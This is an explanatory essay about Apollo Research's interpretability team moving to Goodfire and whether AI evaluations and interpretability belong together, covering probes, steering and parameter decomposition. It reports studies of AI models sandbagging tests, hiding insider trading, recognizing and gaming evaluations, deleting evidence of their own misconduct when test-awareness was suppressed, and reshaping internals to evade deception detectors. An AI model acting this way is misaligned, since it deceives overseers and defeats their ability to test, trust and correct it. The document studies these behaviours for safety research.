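# Apollo Research's interpretability team at Goodfire, and whether evaluations and interpretability belong in one organization

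## How the interpretability team left Apollo for Goodfire

Apollo Research is an AI safety organization that Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and several colleagues started in London in May 2023 to detect deception by AI systems. For about two years, one group at Apollo tested how AI models behave, while another worked on interpretability, the study of the computations inside them. In the first half of 2025, Apollo chose to concentrate on the tests, and three of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, took their work to Goodfire, a startup in that field. Hardly anyone has publicly debated whether Apollo was right to separate the two kinds of research. But any group that wants to know whether to trust an AI system faces the same choice between doing both in one organization and leaving each to specialists.

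### Evaluations, interpretability and scheming

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Researchers usually set the model a task and study its responses. Apollo's evals look mainly for scheming. In a September 2025 interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defined scheming as "AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned goals". A misaligned goal is one that differs from what the system's developers or users intended. Hobbhahn thought that the models of the time were not yet capable of the strong forms of scheming that worry him, in which a system would coherently follow a hidden goal for days or weeks.

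In one of Apollo's evals, from a December 2024 paper, researchers gave a model a set of fairly simple maths questions. The model could learn from material in its working environment that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. Some models got questions wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, even though nobody had told them to protect that ability. Hobbhahn recalled written reasoning in which a model that could answer all ten questions decided to miss six so that the poor result would look realistic. Apollo's staff could catch this with a well-built scenario, the model's answers and its written reasoning, without looking inside the network. Hobbhahn described the daily work as fast trial and error, in which staff build a scenario, run it about a hundred times, read what the model wrote and then adjust.

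Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network consists largely of parameters, which are numbers set during training. It uses them to turn an input into an output layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. Some networks represent the days of the week as seven directions in a plane, so that a simple rotation turns any day into the next. A researcher who finds this learns something about how the network gets from Tuesday to Wednesday that a perfect score on a weekday quiz would not reveal.

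Interpretability appeals to people who worry about scheming. Sharkey told Labenz that his team at Apollo hoped to read the "thoughts, so to speak" of advanced models, so that it could spot deception without relying on the models' outputs.

### Two arms from the start

Apollo Research (2023) introduced itself on 29 May 2023 as an "AI evals research organization" whose agenda covered interpretability and behavioural work. According to a longer version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hobbhahn was the initial director, Sharkey led research and strategy, and Chris Akin ran operations. The initial researchers and engineers were Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge, who soon left on good terms for another job. The group had starter funding and a legal home under the charity Rethink Priorities, but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year.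 It thought interpretability was too immature to use effectively on the most advanced models, so it ran the two arms side by side and hoped to combine them later.

The evals and interpretability teams soon had separate leaders. In an August 2023 hiring post, Apollo Research said that Balesni and Scheurer were driving the evals work with advice from Hobbhahn, and that Bushnaq and Braun were driving interpretability with advice from Sharkey. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later went to Goodfire, while Balesni and Scheurer were still on Apollo's evals team in autumn 2025. Because the teams were already separate, Apollo could narrow its work without splitting up a mixed group, and the interpretability team left with its leadership intact.

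The founders had also called Apollo an evals organization from the first day, even while half of its technical agenda was interpretability, so concentrating on evals in 2025 changed Apollo's work more than its description of itself.

### The plans of December 2024

A few months before the move, Apollo's leaders intended to expand its interpretability work. Hobbhahn, Sharkey, Akin and the head of governance, Charlotte Stix, signed Apollo Research's *18-month update* on 13 December 2024. The update describes three interpretability projects then under way.

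The largest project was a new method for breaking down a network's parameters instead of its activations. The team had spent six months on it, using toy models, which are small networks designed to test particular choices in the method. Apollo reported some encouraging results and was "cautiously optimistic", though problems remained.

A second project tried to detect deception in AI agents by examining their internals. The researchers tested several techniques, including probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as dishonesty. Early results suggested that probes could be one layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough alone. The researchers particularly wanted to know whether probes would still work in more realistic settings, where a model acts as an agent.

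The third project concerned the field as a whole. A large philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to propose a programme to support mechanistic interpretability, and Sharkey was working with many of the field's prominent researchers on a long review of its open problems.

Of these, only the deception project contributed directly to Apollo's business of testing other people's models. The other two served interpretability researchers everywhere, and Apollo's leaders wanted more of that kind of work. They wrote that most research in the field followed directions that the leading AI companies were also pursuing. They thought an organization outside those companies should improve interpretability methods and look for flaws in them, and wrote, "We would like to become that organization". They hoped to expand the team and its range of projects, and were looking for a large funder.

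Apollo lived on grants from foundations and donors, and on contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies. On average, it had kept enough money to last nine months at its current rate of spending, against its own minimum of six. That left little margin for a team that had spent half a year applying its main method to toy models, though it was not an emergency. Apollo was still seeking long-term commitments of a million dollars or more a year, and the time its leaders spent on the search had "meaningfully detracted" from technical work and management. They also wanted to hire more people and pay salaries that were "less uncompetitive".

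Meanwhile, evaluations were bringing Apollo attention and partners. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and *Time* and *The Times* had covered the results. It already had ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. For 2025, it planned to run more evaluations and automate parts of the work.

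The interpretability projects continued in the meantime, and all three had produced something public within eight weeks of the update. Sharkey's LessWrong page, *Lee Sharkey*, lists posts from 25 January 2025 on the parameter method and from 29 January on the review of open problems. Hobbhahn's LessWrong page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists a 6 February post on detecting strategic deception with probes. A failure to deliver was therefore not the reason Apollo dropped the work.

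### Sharkey's account

Sharkey gave the fullest explanation, less than a page of transcript, on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025. He said that "we" had decided it was probably better, at that time, for Apollo to "really double down on the evals side of things". That left his team, which mainly did interpretability, "a bit in the lurch", but he said everyone agreed it was the right step. He confirmed to Labenz that three people had made the move: himself, Braun and Bushnaq.

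Sharkey had earlier introduced Tom McGrath and Eric Ho, who went on to found Goodfire together, and he joked that this gave him a "B character role" in its origins. He thought he had introduced them perhaps six months before Apollo's decision, but it was probably earlier, since Goodfire was already releasing a product in December 2024. He called joining Goodfire a natural fit because the three Apollo researchers could continue the research they had begun at Apollo. He also said he still supported Apollo's work and remained "somewhat involved" there.

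The January 2025 paper on the parameter method came out under Apollo's name. On 3 June, Daniel Filan said in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that Sharkey was at Goodfire and had recently left Apollo. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) all gave Goodfire addresses in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published the same month, and explained in a footnote that Bushnaq and Braun did the work primarily while at Apollo. The three therefore changed employers between February and the start of June. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*, from April, is weak evidence for a date later in that period, because it lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its staff's previous employers but not Apollo.

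Neither organization seems to have announced the move. Goodfire's blog from that spring and summer has posts on the funding round, image models and materials science, and a hopeful essay by Ho about interpretability, but no post welcoming the team. Hobbhahn wrote often on LessWrong between January 2025 and October 2026 about detecting scheming, automating safety research and models that recognize tests, but not about the team's departure.

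Hobbhahn's closest public remark came when 80,000 Hours asked him how research on scheming compares in importance with other safety work. He said that every area was badly short of people, but that "mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations are probably slightly overrepresented" by comparison. This is weak evidence of his reason for the refocus, because he was talking about the whole field, included a large class of evals alongside interpretability, and wanted more research on scheming by any method.

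The reasons for the split therefore rest mainly on Sharkey's brief account. He was in a position to know, but he was also a co-founder who had taken a new job, kept a tie to the old one, and was speaking well of friends, so he had little reason to dwell on any disagreement. The June paper confirms that three people moved, but no one else seems to have confirmed or disputed his claim that "we all agreed".

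He did not say why evals had become the better bet for Apollo. The December update suggests that Apollo cut interpretability because it was the hardest part of its work to fund. The organization was small, its leaders spent too much time raising money, and it had plenty of demand for its tests but no large funder for interpretability in sight. This is an inference from the dates and the finances, and nobody at Apollo has given it as the reason. Sharkey heartily agreed when Labenz suggested that private capital would help his research grow at Goodfire, but that helps explain his move more than Apollo's decision to let the work go.

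### Where the others went

Not all of Apollo's interpretability research moved to Goodfire, though Sharkey's account could give the impression that it did. The parameter work largely moved. The first paper on it had five authors, of whom only Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey went to Goodfire. The other two were Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel.

Heimersheim's work at Apollo included parameter decomposition and applied projects that used interpretability to detect deception in language models, according to FAR.AI's staff page *Stefan Heimersheim*. He then moved to FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, where he stayed until February 2026 before joining Google DeepMind. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper from his last month at FAR.AI, studies what happens when developers train a model against a detector that reads its internals. The model can learn to change its internal representations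 so that the detector misses the deception, or to produce deceptive text with justifications that get past the detector, though a suitable training set-up can suppress both. This is close to the question that Apollo's second project opened in 2024, which Heimersheim had worked on there.

Mendel had left a month before the December update, so the refocus cannot have caused his departure. Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel* describes him as a former interpretability research scientist at Apollo who joined the foundation in November 2024 to find promising safety research to support. Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*, from the same foundation under its present name, now lists him as a senior program officer.

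At least one person stayed and changed teams. Apollo's job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), open until the end of October 2025, lists Nix Goldowsky-Dill, who used to work on interpretability, as a member of the evals team. The advertisement also includes the line "We are not hiring for interpretability roles," which shows that Apollo did not plan to rebuild its interpretability team.

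Sharkey had said that the three moved so that they could continue what they were doing, and their work did continue at Goodfire without an obvious break. *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists him as a principal investigator there. The June 2025 paper still dealt only with toy models. Bushnaq's LessWrong page, *Lucius Bushnaq*, shows that he and his colleagues linked to a new paper on Goodfire's site, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in May 2026, and that in June he posted an exploration of how the method might apply to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

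### Apollo after the refocus

Apollo also expanded beyond evals. By the time of the autumn 2025 advertisement, the evals team was also recruiting for work on monitoring AI agents in use and on what Apollo calls the science of scheming, the study of why models scheme and which parts of their training cause it. In January 2026 the organization became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and set up a product team.

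Apollo Research later put the science of scheming ahead of evals, which its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes as "now our second priority". Apollo argues that a test describes the model under test. Evals can suggest hypotheses about how current training shapes behaviour, but they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against such preferences will fail. Among other things, it is studying whether misalignment gets worse as developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train models on longer and longer tasks.

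Part of the concern is that models increasingly reason about who is checking them. Apollo Research reports that advanced models can develop extensive reasoning about oversight on their own during training, and that they look better aligned when they reason this way. A good test result may therefore reflect this reasoning rather than better alignment. Apollo is responding by studying how the behaviour arises during training. It still considers regular evaluation of new models central, because researchers need to see many models to tell a general pattern from a quirk of one.

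The update lists no interpretability team. Besides the scheming researchers, it lists a monitoring team and a governance team. The monitoring team builds systems that watch coding agents for failures, from leaked passwords and other secrets to attempts to escape oversight, and sells a product called Watcher that can block an agent's action as it happens. The governance team works on loss of control over AI systems, companies' use of their own models before release, and the automation of AI research, and has a Washington office planned for June 2026.

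Apollo still wants closer access to the models it tests. In posts on 30 September and 1 October 2026, it called for embedded evaluators with persistent, deep access at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

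## The case for doing evaluations and interpretability together

In May 2023, long before Apollo asked for embedded evaluators, its founders argued that testing behaviour would eventually stop working and that evaluators would then need interpretability.

A behavioural test shows how a model acts in one situation. A model that can deceive people and recognize the test can behave well until the test ends, and so score the same as a model that behaves well everywhere. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to pass every behavioural test this way. Evaluators would therefore need some white-box access to a model's activations or parameters, as well as black-box access to its inputs and outputs. They would also need tools to interpret those billions of numbers. No such tools were ready for the most advanced models, so Apollo started with separate arms for evaluations and interpretability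 and put off combining them.

The founders expected interpretability researchers to gain too. They wanted to grade interpretability tools on tasks with known answers, such as finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a network to change its behaviour). In a summary of a paper on white-box access, Apollo Research also argued that evaluators get stronger assurance from knowing that a model behaves well for the right reasons than from only observing its good behaviour.

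Most of this is an argument for access and tools. Evaluators could use tools someone else invented, as hospitals use scanners they did not design. The case for a single organization also needs evidence that the two groups do better work together than they would by reading each other's papers.

### A deception detector from both teams' work

Apollo's clearest attempt at the combination was *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Hobbhahn. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose parameters Meta publishes, so they could read any of its activations.

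A linear probe computes a score *w·a + b*, where *a* is the list of activations at some point in the network, *w* is a list with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Training means choosing *w* and *b* so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. The researchers tried two training sets, one that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another that contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

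They then tested the probes on more realistic deception. In one setting, Llama plays a stock trader that acts on an inside tip and hides this from its manager. Apollo's evals researchers had devised this scenario in 2023. In another, from researchers at Anthropic, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the setting.

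A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold. The researchers set theirs so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger a false alarm, and at that threshold the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Those figures still mean that most flags are false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a company runs the probe over 100,000 harmless responses and 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags about 1,000 of the harmless responses and 95 to 99 of the deceptive ones, so a reviewer has about 1,100 responses to check, of which roughly one in eleven is deceptive. If there are only ten deceptive responses, about one flagged response in a hundred is deceptive.

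False alarms could also be more common in practice, because the researchers measured the 1% rate on chats unrelated to deception. A probe might react to the topic of deception, so it could flag an honest model that explains how a fraud works. The researchers thought probes were promising for future monitoring but did not yet perform well enough for a robust defence.

The study is moderately good evidence for doing evaluations and interpretability together. The interpretability researchers needed examples of a model deceiving someone in a plausible situation, and their colleagues had already built one such scenario. But that scenario had been public since 2023, and the team took its other scenario from a different company's published work. So although sharing an organization probably saved time, outsiders could have done the same study.

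### Whether an unreliable detector is worth having

The founding argument assumes that a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computations. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this persuasive. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that people who reason this way hold evaluations and interpretability to different standards. He agreed that behaviour can mislead, but argued that interpretability has problems that may be just as hard.

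Networks can spread one concept across many neurons, and current interpretability tools miss part of what a network computes. Researchers also struggle to tell how much they have understood, because they have no known correct answer to check their explanations against. Finding deception inside a model would be informative, but failing to find any is weak evidence that there is none, because it may lie in the part nobody has explained. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that known tools miss them, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* has since documented something like this in models trained against a detector.

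One commenter on Nanda's post replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of the tiny pieces of a model they try to explain. The first commenter's plan is therefore a long way off. Nanda was unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might eventually achieve.

Nanda still did not recommend giving up. A weak signal is useful if it fails for different reasons from the other signals, and probes take very little compute to run. He suggested running probes first, then applying a check that takes more compute to the responses they flag. In the example above, a second AI system would read 1,100 responses closely instead of 100,100.

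Hobbhahn wants something similar. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in December 2025, he described a large set of detection methods that work in unrelated ways, including written reasoning, probes, other interpretability tools and evals. Developers would never train against some of these methods, and would use them to check whether a model had merely learned to fool the rest. He thought the field was very far from this, and said that interpretability "currently doesn't really work". He had co-written the probe study seven months before the recording, so either he was referring to more ambitious methods or he did not think that catching 95% of cases was enough for a detector to count as working.

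Another commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence. An outside evaluator's findings are of little use if the developer or a regulator does not believe them. Evaluators can use suspicious activations to decide where to look for behaviour that others will accept as proof, which is a practical reason to connect the two kinds of research.

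### Testing a model that recognizes the test

Nanda also asked whether researchers could use interpretability to stop a model from treating a test as a test. Evaluators have more reason to want this now that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become much more common. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. He also described models that search their working environment for the script that will grade them.

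Apollo and OpenAI measured how much thoughts about being tested affect the behavior of OpenAI's o3 model by editing its written reasoning. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed such thoughts. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them. The experiment required more access than an ordinary customer has, but no interpretability. However, this method can't remove thoughts that the model never wrote down.

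The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the document of test results that accompanied the model in autumn 2025, describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested when it didn't put that awareness in writing. They recorded the model's activations for pairs of contrasting sentences. One sentence might describe the assistant as undergoing testing, and the other as having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, *v*, that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model worked on a task, the researchers shifted its activations away from that direction, replacing *a* with *a − kv*. If *k* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. They also used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active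 at once.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Normal model mentions being tested | Normal model misbehaves | Model misbehaves with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

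In one of the invented situations, the model finds evidence of its own misconduct and can delete it without leaving a record. Normally it emphatically refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model may have been treating the situation as a test without mentioning it.

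Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized tests, but that it had also improved. Even when the researchers suppressed this recognition most effectively, the model misbehaved less often in the invented situations than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which did so 11% of the time. Pushing the model along ten random feature directions produced no misbehaviour, so it is less likely that any hard push would have had the same effect as the suppression. The researchers could not rule out that the directions they suppressed mixed "this is a test" with something about ethics, or that suppressing them had made the model reason worse.

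For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a weaker result. Suppressing one direction made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the researchers also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for awareness of being tested that the model had not written down. Suppression had almost eliminated written remarks about testing, but this unwritten awareness remained fairly common. The near-zero blackmail rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because in many runs the model probably still registered that it was being tested.

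Apollo examined both models from outside and could conclude much less. Fortune (2025) quoted Apollo as saying it could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Apollo could not produce meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was too high, according to the critical LessWrong essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. In May 2026, Apollo was still asking developers to give outside evaluators an equivalent of the developers' own steering tools, which implies that outsiders did not generally have them.

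The contrast favours combining the two kinds of research, since Anthropic's staff used interpretability to get usable results from a behavioural test that outsiders could only distrust. But it is weak evidence that Apollo should have kept its own interpretability team, because Sharkey's group would still have needed Sonnet 4.5's activations to run the experiment.

In later models, written reasoning has become a poorer guide to whether the model is aware of being tested. Apollo Research cites rates of 6.5% for unwritten awareness and 0.8% for written awareness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of the awareness. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more written awareness than in earlier models, and internal representations that seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects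 on behaviour had so far been modest, a conclusion Anthropic could reach partly because it could examine the model's internals.

### What interpretability researchers need from evaluators

Anthropic's experiment also influenced how other interpretability researchers choose their work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now picks proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal, and judges methods by how well they do on them. He cited Anthropic's work on Sonnet because simple steering had done better than more complex methods. He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes" for similar reasons, calling them a simple and boring technique that works.

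Nanda was arguing for a way of choosing research, and did not say which organization the researchers should work in. But a team that works this way depends on whoever builds the tasks. To find out whether a method can detect lying, the team needs a situation in which a model really lies and some way to know that it did. Evaluators specialize in building those situations. The tasks also go out of date, because newer models may recognize a scenario as a test when older ones did not. A team that waits for evaluators to publish will often be working with scenarios that new models already recognize, and may mistake a model's reaction to an obvious test for a sign of deception.

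The case for close contact is strongest for applied work. It is much weaker for long-term research such as parameter decomposition, which was still at the toy-model stage when the team left Apollo.

### Organizations that do both

Anthropic combines evaluations and interpretability most visibly. Before it releases a model, its staff run behavioural audits, look for internal features that changed during training and suppress some of them to see what happens. Google DeepMind also has researchers in both fields, and Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that a few people there were building evals for situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has studied model internals as well as behaviour. Hobbhahn understood that at least a handful of its staff worked on scheming and loss of control, among the institute's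 many other topics.

METR, an American non-profit, focuses on evaluations. Hobbhahn described its work as mostly about how autonomously AI systems can act and how well they can do AI research. It can still use interpretability evidence that others produce. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic's case relied partly on interpretability investigations, which METR could examine along with the other evidence. A reviewer in this position depends on the developer to run the right experiments, but it can ask for others and say publicly if the answers are inadequate.

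These cases do not show how much an in-house interpretability team contributes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind own the models they study, while METR and the British institute must negotiate for access, so differences in their results could come from access as easily as from staffing. A better test would compare two outside evaluators with the same access, only one of which had interpretability researchers.

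### Access or a team

Apollo's own requests have mostly been for access. In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing group AVERI asked developers to give evaluators raw written reasoning, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune a model. They also asked that outside evaluators get any kind of access the developer's own evaluators had used, unless the developer could show that the outside evaluators did not need it. To protect trade secrets, they suggested running the most sensitive tests in isolated environments.

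On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research called for evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. It argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems had arisen much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would have "employee-equivalent access", check specific safety claims and report publicly on what they found. In a related proposal, Apollo Research said they might examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how its staff responded to warning signs. Much of this work involves investigating how a model was trained, which evaluators can do without interpreting its activations.

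Other parts do need interpretability skills. An evaluator with access to activations has to find a direction that represents testing, choose how strongly to steer along it, and notice when steering has only damaged the model. The Opus 4.6 result shows how easy it is to make a mistake, since a researcher who checked only the written reasoning would have thought the suppression had worked. But these methods are established, and a few experienced people could apply them without a large group developing new ones.

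Access to a model's internals therefore seems to matter more to an outside evaluator than a full interpretability team. Apollo could probably have repeated Anthropic's suppression tests on its own scenarios if it had had Sonnet 4.5's activations and two or three people who knew how to steer a model. Its whole 2024 interpretability team could not have started those tests with only black-box access.

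## The case for separate organizations

If evaluators mainly need access and a few people who can apply methods that already work, the researchers who invent new methods can work elsewhere. Arguably they should, because evaluators have to keep up with release dates and clients, while a new interpretability method may take years of work on models that nobody uses, and may fail. An organization that does both must keep deciding which gets the next engineer, and it will usually choose the more urgent evaluation work.

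Nobody at Apollo or Goodfire seems to have published this argument in full. Sharkey said only that Apollo had decided to concentrate on evals. The rest of the argument is an inference from what he and his colleagues wrote for other purposes.

### Fundamental and applied interpretability

The most useful distinction comes from Sharkey's *Fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research*, written in 2023, the year he co-founded Apollo. He borrowed it from physics. Fundamental research looks for better ways to think about the structure of what a network has learned, while applied research uses existing methods to learn facts about particular networks. Sharkey admitted that the line is often blurred. By this standard, Apollo's deception probes were applied work, and its parameter research was mostly fundamental because it started from a new idea of what a network's parts are.

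He considered both kinds of work essential but gave priority to fundamental work. Researchers could use existing methods to find representations they were looking for, but not to list everything in a network, so nobody could be confident that a model contained nothing dangerous. He called the missing ability "comprehensive interpretability" and suspected that most of the safety benefits would arrive only when the field crossed a threshold close to it.

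Sharkey drew no conclusion about organizations from this. But if he was right, an evaluator that pays for fundamental research will get little it can use in its tests for years, and perhaps nothing. The threshold is open to doubt, since Apollo's probes and Anthropic's steering experiments were useful well below it. Those results came from simple tools, however, so they support applied work more than they support keeping a fundamental team.

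In the same post, Sharkey named dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as one of his main bets for comprehensive interpretability. By January 2025, he and his colleagues had published a list of its problems and a proposed replacement. Researchers should be free to change their minds, but a company that needs a test before its next release can't plan around such changes.

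### Release dates and research time

Apollo's evals team also changed direction, but much faster and for different reasons. According to Apollo's December 2024 update, the team had until about November mainly tested whether models could scheme at all. Several could, so Apollo dropped the general argument that models were safe because they could not scheme. The team planned to spend the next six months testing whether models could sabotage AI research. In about the second quarter of 2025, it would turn to safeguards that would hold even if a model was scheming. The timing of these plans depended largely on the newest models.

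Evaluators' work has since become even more closely tied to developers' schedules. On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months with OpenAI, covering training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The parameter research, by contrast, took about two years to get from its first experiments to a small language model, and no product launch depended on it.

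Both teams drew on the same scarce resources. In an early funding appeal on the charity funding site Manifund (*Apollo Research*), Apollo wrote that both agendas were limited only by the number of experiments it could run. It added that its small cash reserve made planning harder and might prevent it from hiring very senior staff. Each engineer who joined one team was therefore unavailable to the other. Apollo's later trouble with fundraising would have made it harder to decide how to divide staff between them.

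The interpretability researchers also had many of their closest scientific colleagues elsewhere, so they could leave Apollo without losing touch with the people who understood their work best. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review, had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, among others.

The case for separation is weaker for rich companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can pay for both kinds of research and protect the slower kind from the faster. A smaller organization could try to do the same with a separate budget, which is roughly what Apollo had in mind when it looked for a large funder. The case therefore applies mostly to small organizations without such a funder, and it would have been weaker for Apollo if Apollo had found one.

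### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The research that moved to Goodfire shows why this kind of work is hard to fit around an evaluator's deadlines. It began with a complaint about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A researcher might use an SAE to find a feature that is active when a text mentions Paris, but this doesn't explain how the model's parameters produced the feature or what later layers do with it.

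Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying a model without studying its parameters to studying a program through its runtime variables without reading the source code. Goodfire's scientific case for the research is that understanding how a model does something, as well as what it represents, eventually requires studying the parameters.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. A larger SAE tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) illustrated the problem in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with a layer that performs a single linear transformation. A dictionary method can describe that one transformation with more and more features, each active on fewer inputs.

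*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between features and parameters makes it hard to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike those that researchers studied. Evaluators have the same difficulty with behavioural tests. A method that solved it would be very valuable to them, which is the best reason for an evaluator to want somebody to do this research.

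### Splitting up the parameters

The January 2025 paper introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers, *θ*, and looks for parts *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, each a list of the same length. The parts should add up to the original parameters (*P₁ + P₂ + … = θ*), and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each part should also be simple, which in practice means involving few layers and few independent directions within them.

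The paper gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters that store this fact may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but they still form one part. When an input has nothing to do with the sky, a researcher should be able to delete that part without changing the output.

To find such parts, APD estimates how much each one contributed to an output, keeps a fixed number of those with the highest scores, and trains them to reproduce the whole network's output. It worked on toy models that the researchers already knew how to divide correctly into parts. One model used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and APD found a part for each function.

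The method was not practical for much else because each part took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess how many parts an input would need, and a bad guess could spoil the result.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, reduced both problems. A network stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are grids of numbers. SPD writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each made by multiplying two lists of numbers, *U* and *V*. Each part responds to activations along *V* and adds its result along *U*. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while one rank-one part needs only 3,840 numbers. Researchers can later group parts that belong together.

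SPD also replaces the fixed number of parts with a learned estimate. For each part and each input, a small additional network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues then multiply the part by a random mask, *m = g + (1 − g)r*, with *r* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and train the masked network to give the same output as the original.

If *g* is 0.2, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8*r*, which ranges from 0.2 to 1. When *r* is 0.5, the part runs at 60% of its normal strength. Training therefore checks that the network still works with up to 80% of this part removed. A part with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, and a part with an importance of 0 can run at any strength from zero to full. A penalty pushes all the importances down, because otherwise the small network could get a perfect match by giving every part an importance of 1.

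An unneeded part must be safe to remove by any amount, in any combination with the others. Deleting all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to some quantity inside the network and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant. But if the first runs at 30% strength and the second at 90%, the quantity shifts by 1.5 − 4.5 = −3, and the output may change.

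The rule also prevents a trivial solution. Without it, a method could create a separate part for every training example and switch on only the matching one, which would reproduce every output perfectly but explain nothing about the network. When the other parts are partly switched on too, they interfere, and the output no longer matches the network's.

### From toy models to a language model

SPD found the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones. But random masks will rarely produce the most damaging combination among thousands of parts. AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which the team published in May 2026, adds a search for masks that change the output as much as possible within the limits set by the importances. It also penalizes parts that are important on many inputs, with the aim of separating mechanisms that might otherwise be merged.

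The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, containing about 28 million parameters, and left out the tables that convert between pieces of text and activations. According to the paper's online version, they allowed for 38,912 rank-one parts, and the method used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of the parts used, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

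They then measured how well the decomposed model predicted text. A lower loss means better prediction. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text as well as the decomposed model.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
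| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
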